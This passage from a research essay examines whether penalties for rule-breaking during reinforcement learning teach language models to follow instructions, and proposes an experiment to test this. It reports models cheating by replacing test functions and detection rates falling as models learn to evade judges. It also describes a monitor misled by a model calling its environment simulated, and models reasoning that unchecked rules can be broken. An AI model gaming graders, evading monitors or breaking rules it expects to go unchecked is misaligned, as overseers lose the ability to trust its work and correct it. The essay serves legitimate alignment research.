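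The failed run illustrates the penalty threshold described earlier. A cheating answer earned 0.5 points if the detector caught it and 3.5 if the detector missed it. With 90% detection, cheating averaged 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure that the detector didn't flag. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1. The researchers expected that to prevent the failure but warned that a larger penalty would also make false alarms more harmful.

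Detection accuracy also fell by about 16 points from start to finish in runs where the model learned to cheat. In one of these runs, the researchers used a judge model and discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them. The answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to prove that the model had learned to evade detection, but the pattern fits the earlier warning that the detection rate can fall during training.

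This experiment comes closest to testing an adherence reward against strong outcome pressure, but the prompt contained no instruction against replacing the test function, so the penalty enforced a fixed, unstated rule. To succeed on the new problems, the model only had to avoid the same trick when the test function had a different name.

### Does a penalty cancel outcome pressure?

The argument for adherence rewards is that training will favor following an instruction if breaking it loses more reward than it gains, and that a model with enough practice will also follow instructions that nobody scores. The argument depends on four premises, and the studies support some better than others.

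| Premise | Closest test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The checker detects violations | Qwen3-4B with detectors of different accuracy | Violations in long agent tasks |
| The penalty is large enough | The failed run with 90% detection | How results change as the penalty varies |
| Training includes costly constraints | The ban on replacing the test function | Explicit instructions that vary between prompts |
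| The lesson transfers | None for costly constraints | Costly instructions without a score |

Violations are harder to detect on the tasks where they matter most. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in transcripts that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Ignoring false alarms, if success earns 1 point, a penalty of about 1.2 points cancels the expected gain from cheating at the higher detection rates. At 42% detection, the penalty has to be about 2.4 points, which increases the risk of the inaction trap.

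A model's explanations can also mislead a checker. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in a serious incident involving Mythos 5, because the model had described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half. A judge model that assigns penalties could make the same mistake, and training would then reward explanations that mislead the judge.

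Most adherence training lacks constraints that conflict with task success. The constraints in open training recipes rarely affect whether the model succeeds, and RLVP's rules are designed not to. Penalizing violations of such rules may teach useful habits, but the model gets no practice at giving up a reward to follow an instruction.

The weakest premise is transfer, because a model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model basing its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises the possibility that such a model learns that the grader rewards good behavior, and that this lesson might not carry over to situations without a clear grader. Anthropic's model from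 the 80 exploitable environments fits this concern, since it appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader.

Similar reasoning sometimes appears in ordinary training. Anthropic used a classifier to find episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued that it could ignore it, and then violated it. For Mythos 5, the rate of such episodes was 3.4% early in training and 2.0% late. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In one, it decided that force-quitting a program was technically against the rules but that the grading depended only on the final file. With an adherence reward for that rule, the model could no longer break it in that task without losing reward, but it might reason the same way about another rule that isn't scored.

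Anthropic found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced this kind of biased reasoning in scenarios kept out of training, some of which involved explicit prohibitions. It also reports that such environments can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking. The falling rate for Mythos 5 suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make the problem worse. But alignment environments are a broad category, so these results don't show that a penalty for breaking particular instructions would have the same effect.

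### The missing experiment

To test transfer directly, researchers would have to vary only the adherence reward, then measure how often the agent follows instructions that the reward never covered and that make it less likely to succeed at its task. They could train several copies of one coding agent on the same tasks, with the same prompts and task reward. Every prompt would contain one instruction that doesn't affect the agent's chance of success and one that lowers it.

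| Version | Instructions that affect the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Outcome-neutral only, such as a lowercase summary |
| 3 | One costly instruction, such as the ban on editing tests |
| 4 | Several different costly instructions |

The test would use other instructions that lower task success when followed, such as installing no new packages or leaving the customer database alone. Programs would check whether the agent followed them, but only after training. The instructions should not appear in the training prompts, because VerIF's code-only run suggests that a model can learn to neglect constraints that appear repeatedly in training but are not scored. The researchers would also need to confirm that following each instruction lowers success, by comparing the agent's results with the forbidden action blocked and with it allowed.

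Half the test tasks should be solvable within the rules, and half should be impossible without breaking them. The impossible tasks allow a clean count of violations, and the solvable ones show whether an agent has learned to give up. Adding a few new instructions that don't affect task success would help distinguish a willingness to fail rather than break a rule from a general improvement in following instructions.

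Each version would need more than three training runs. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, most runs ended either with almost no cheating or with cheating in 40% to 60% of answers. If a method fails in a third of runs, three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time, but ten will all succeed less than 2% of the time. Each Qwen3-4B run took about three hours on four high-end processors, so ten runs of each of the four versions would take about five days on the same hardware. Long agent tasks would take longer.

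If only the scored instructions improved, the penalty would have taught the agent only those specific rules. If versions 3 and 4 also broke fewer new instructions than version 1 when compliance meant giving up reward, and version 2 did not, practice at giving up reward would be the likely cause. A larger gain in version 4 than in version 3 would suggest that variety helps. The researchers could then repeat the test with a note in the prompt saying that nobody will check whether the agent follows the instruction. If violations returned, the agent would probably have learned to follow instructions only when it expected a grader to check.
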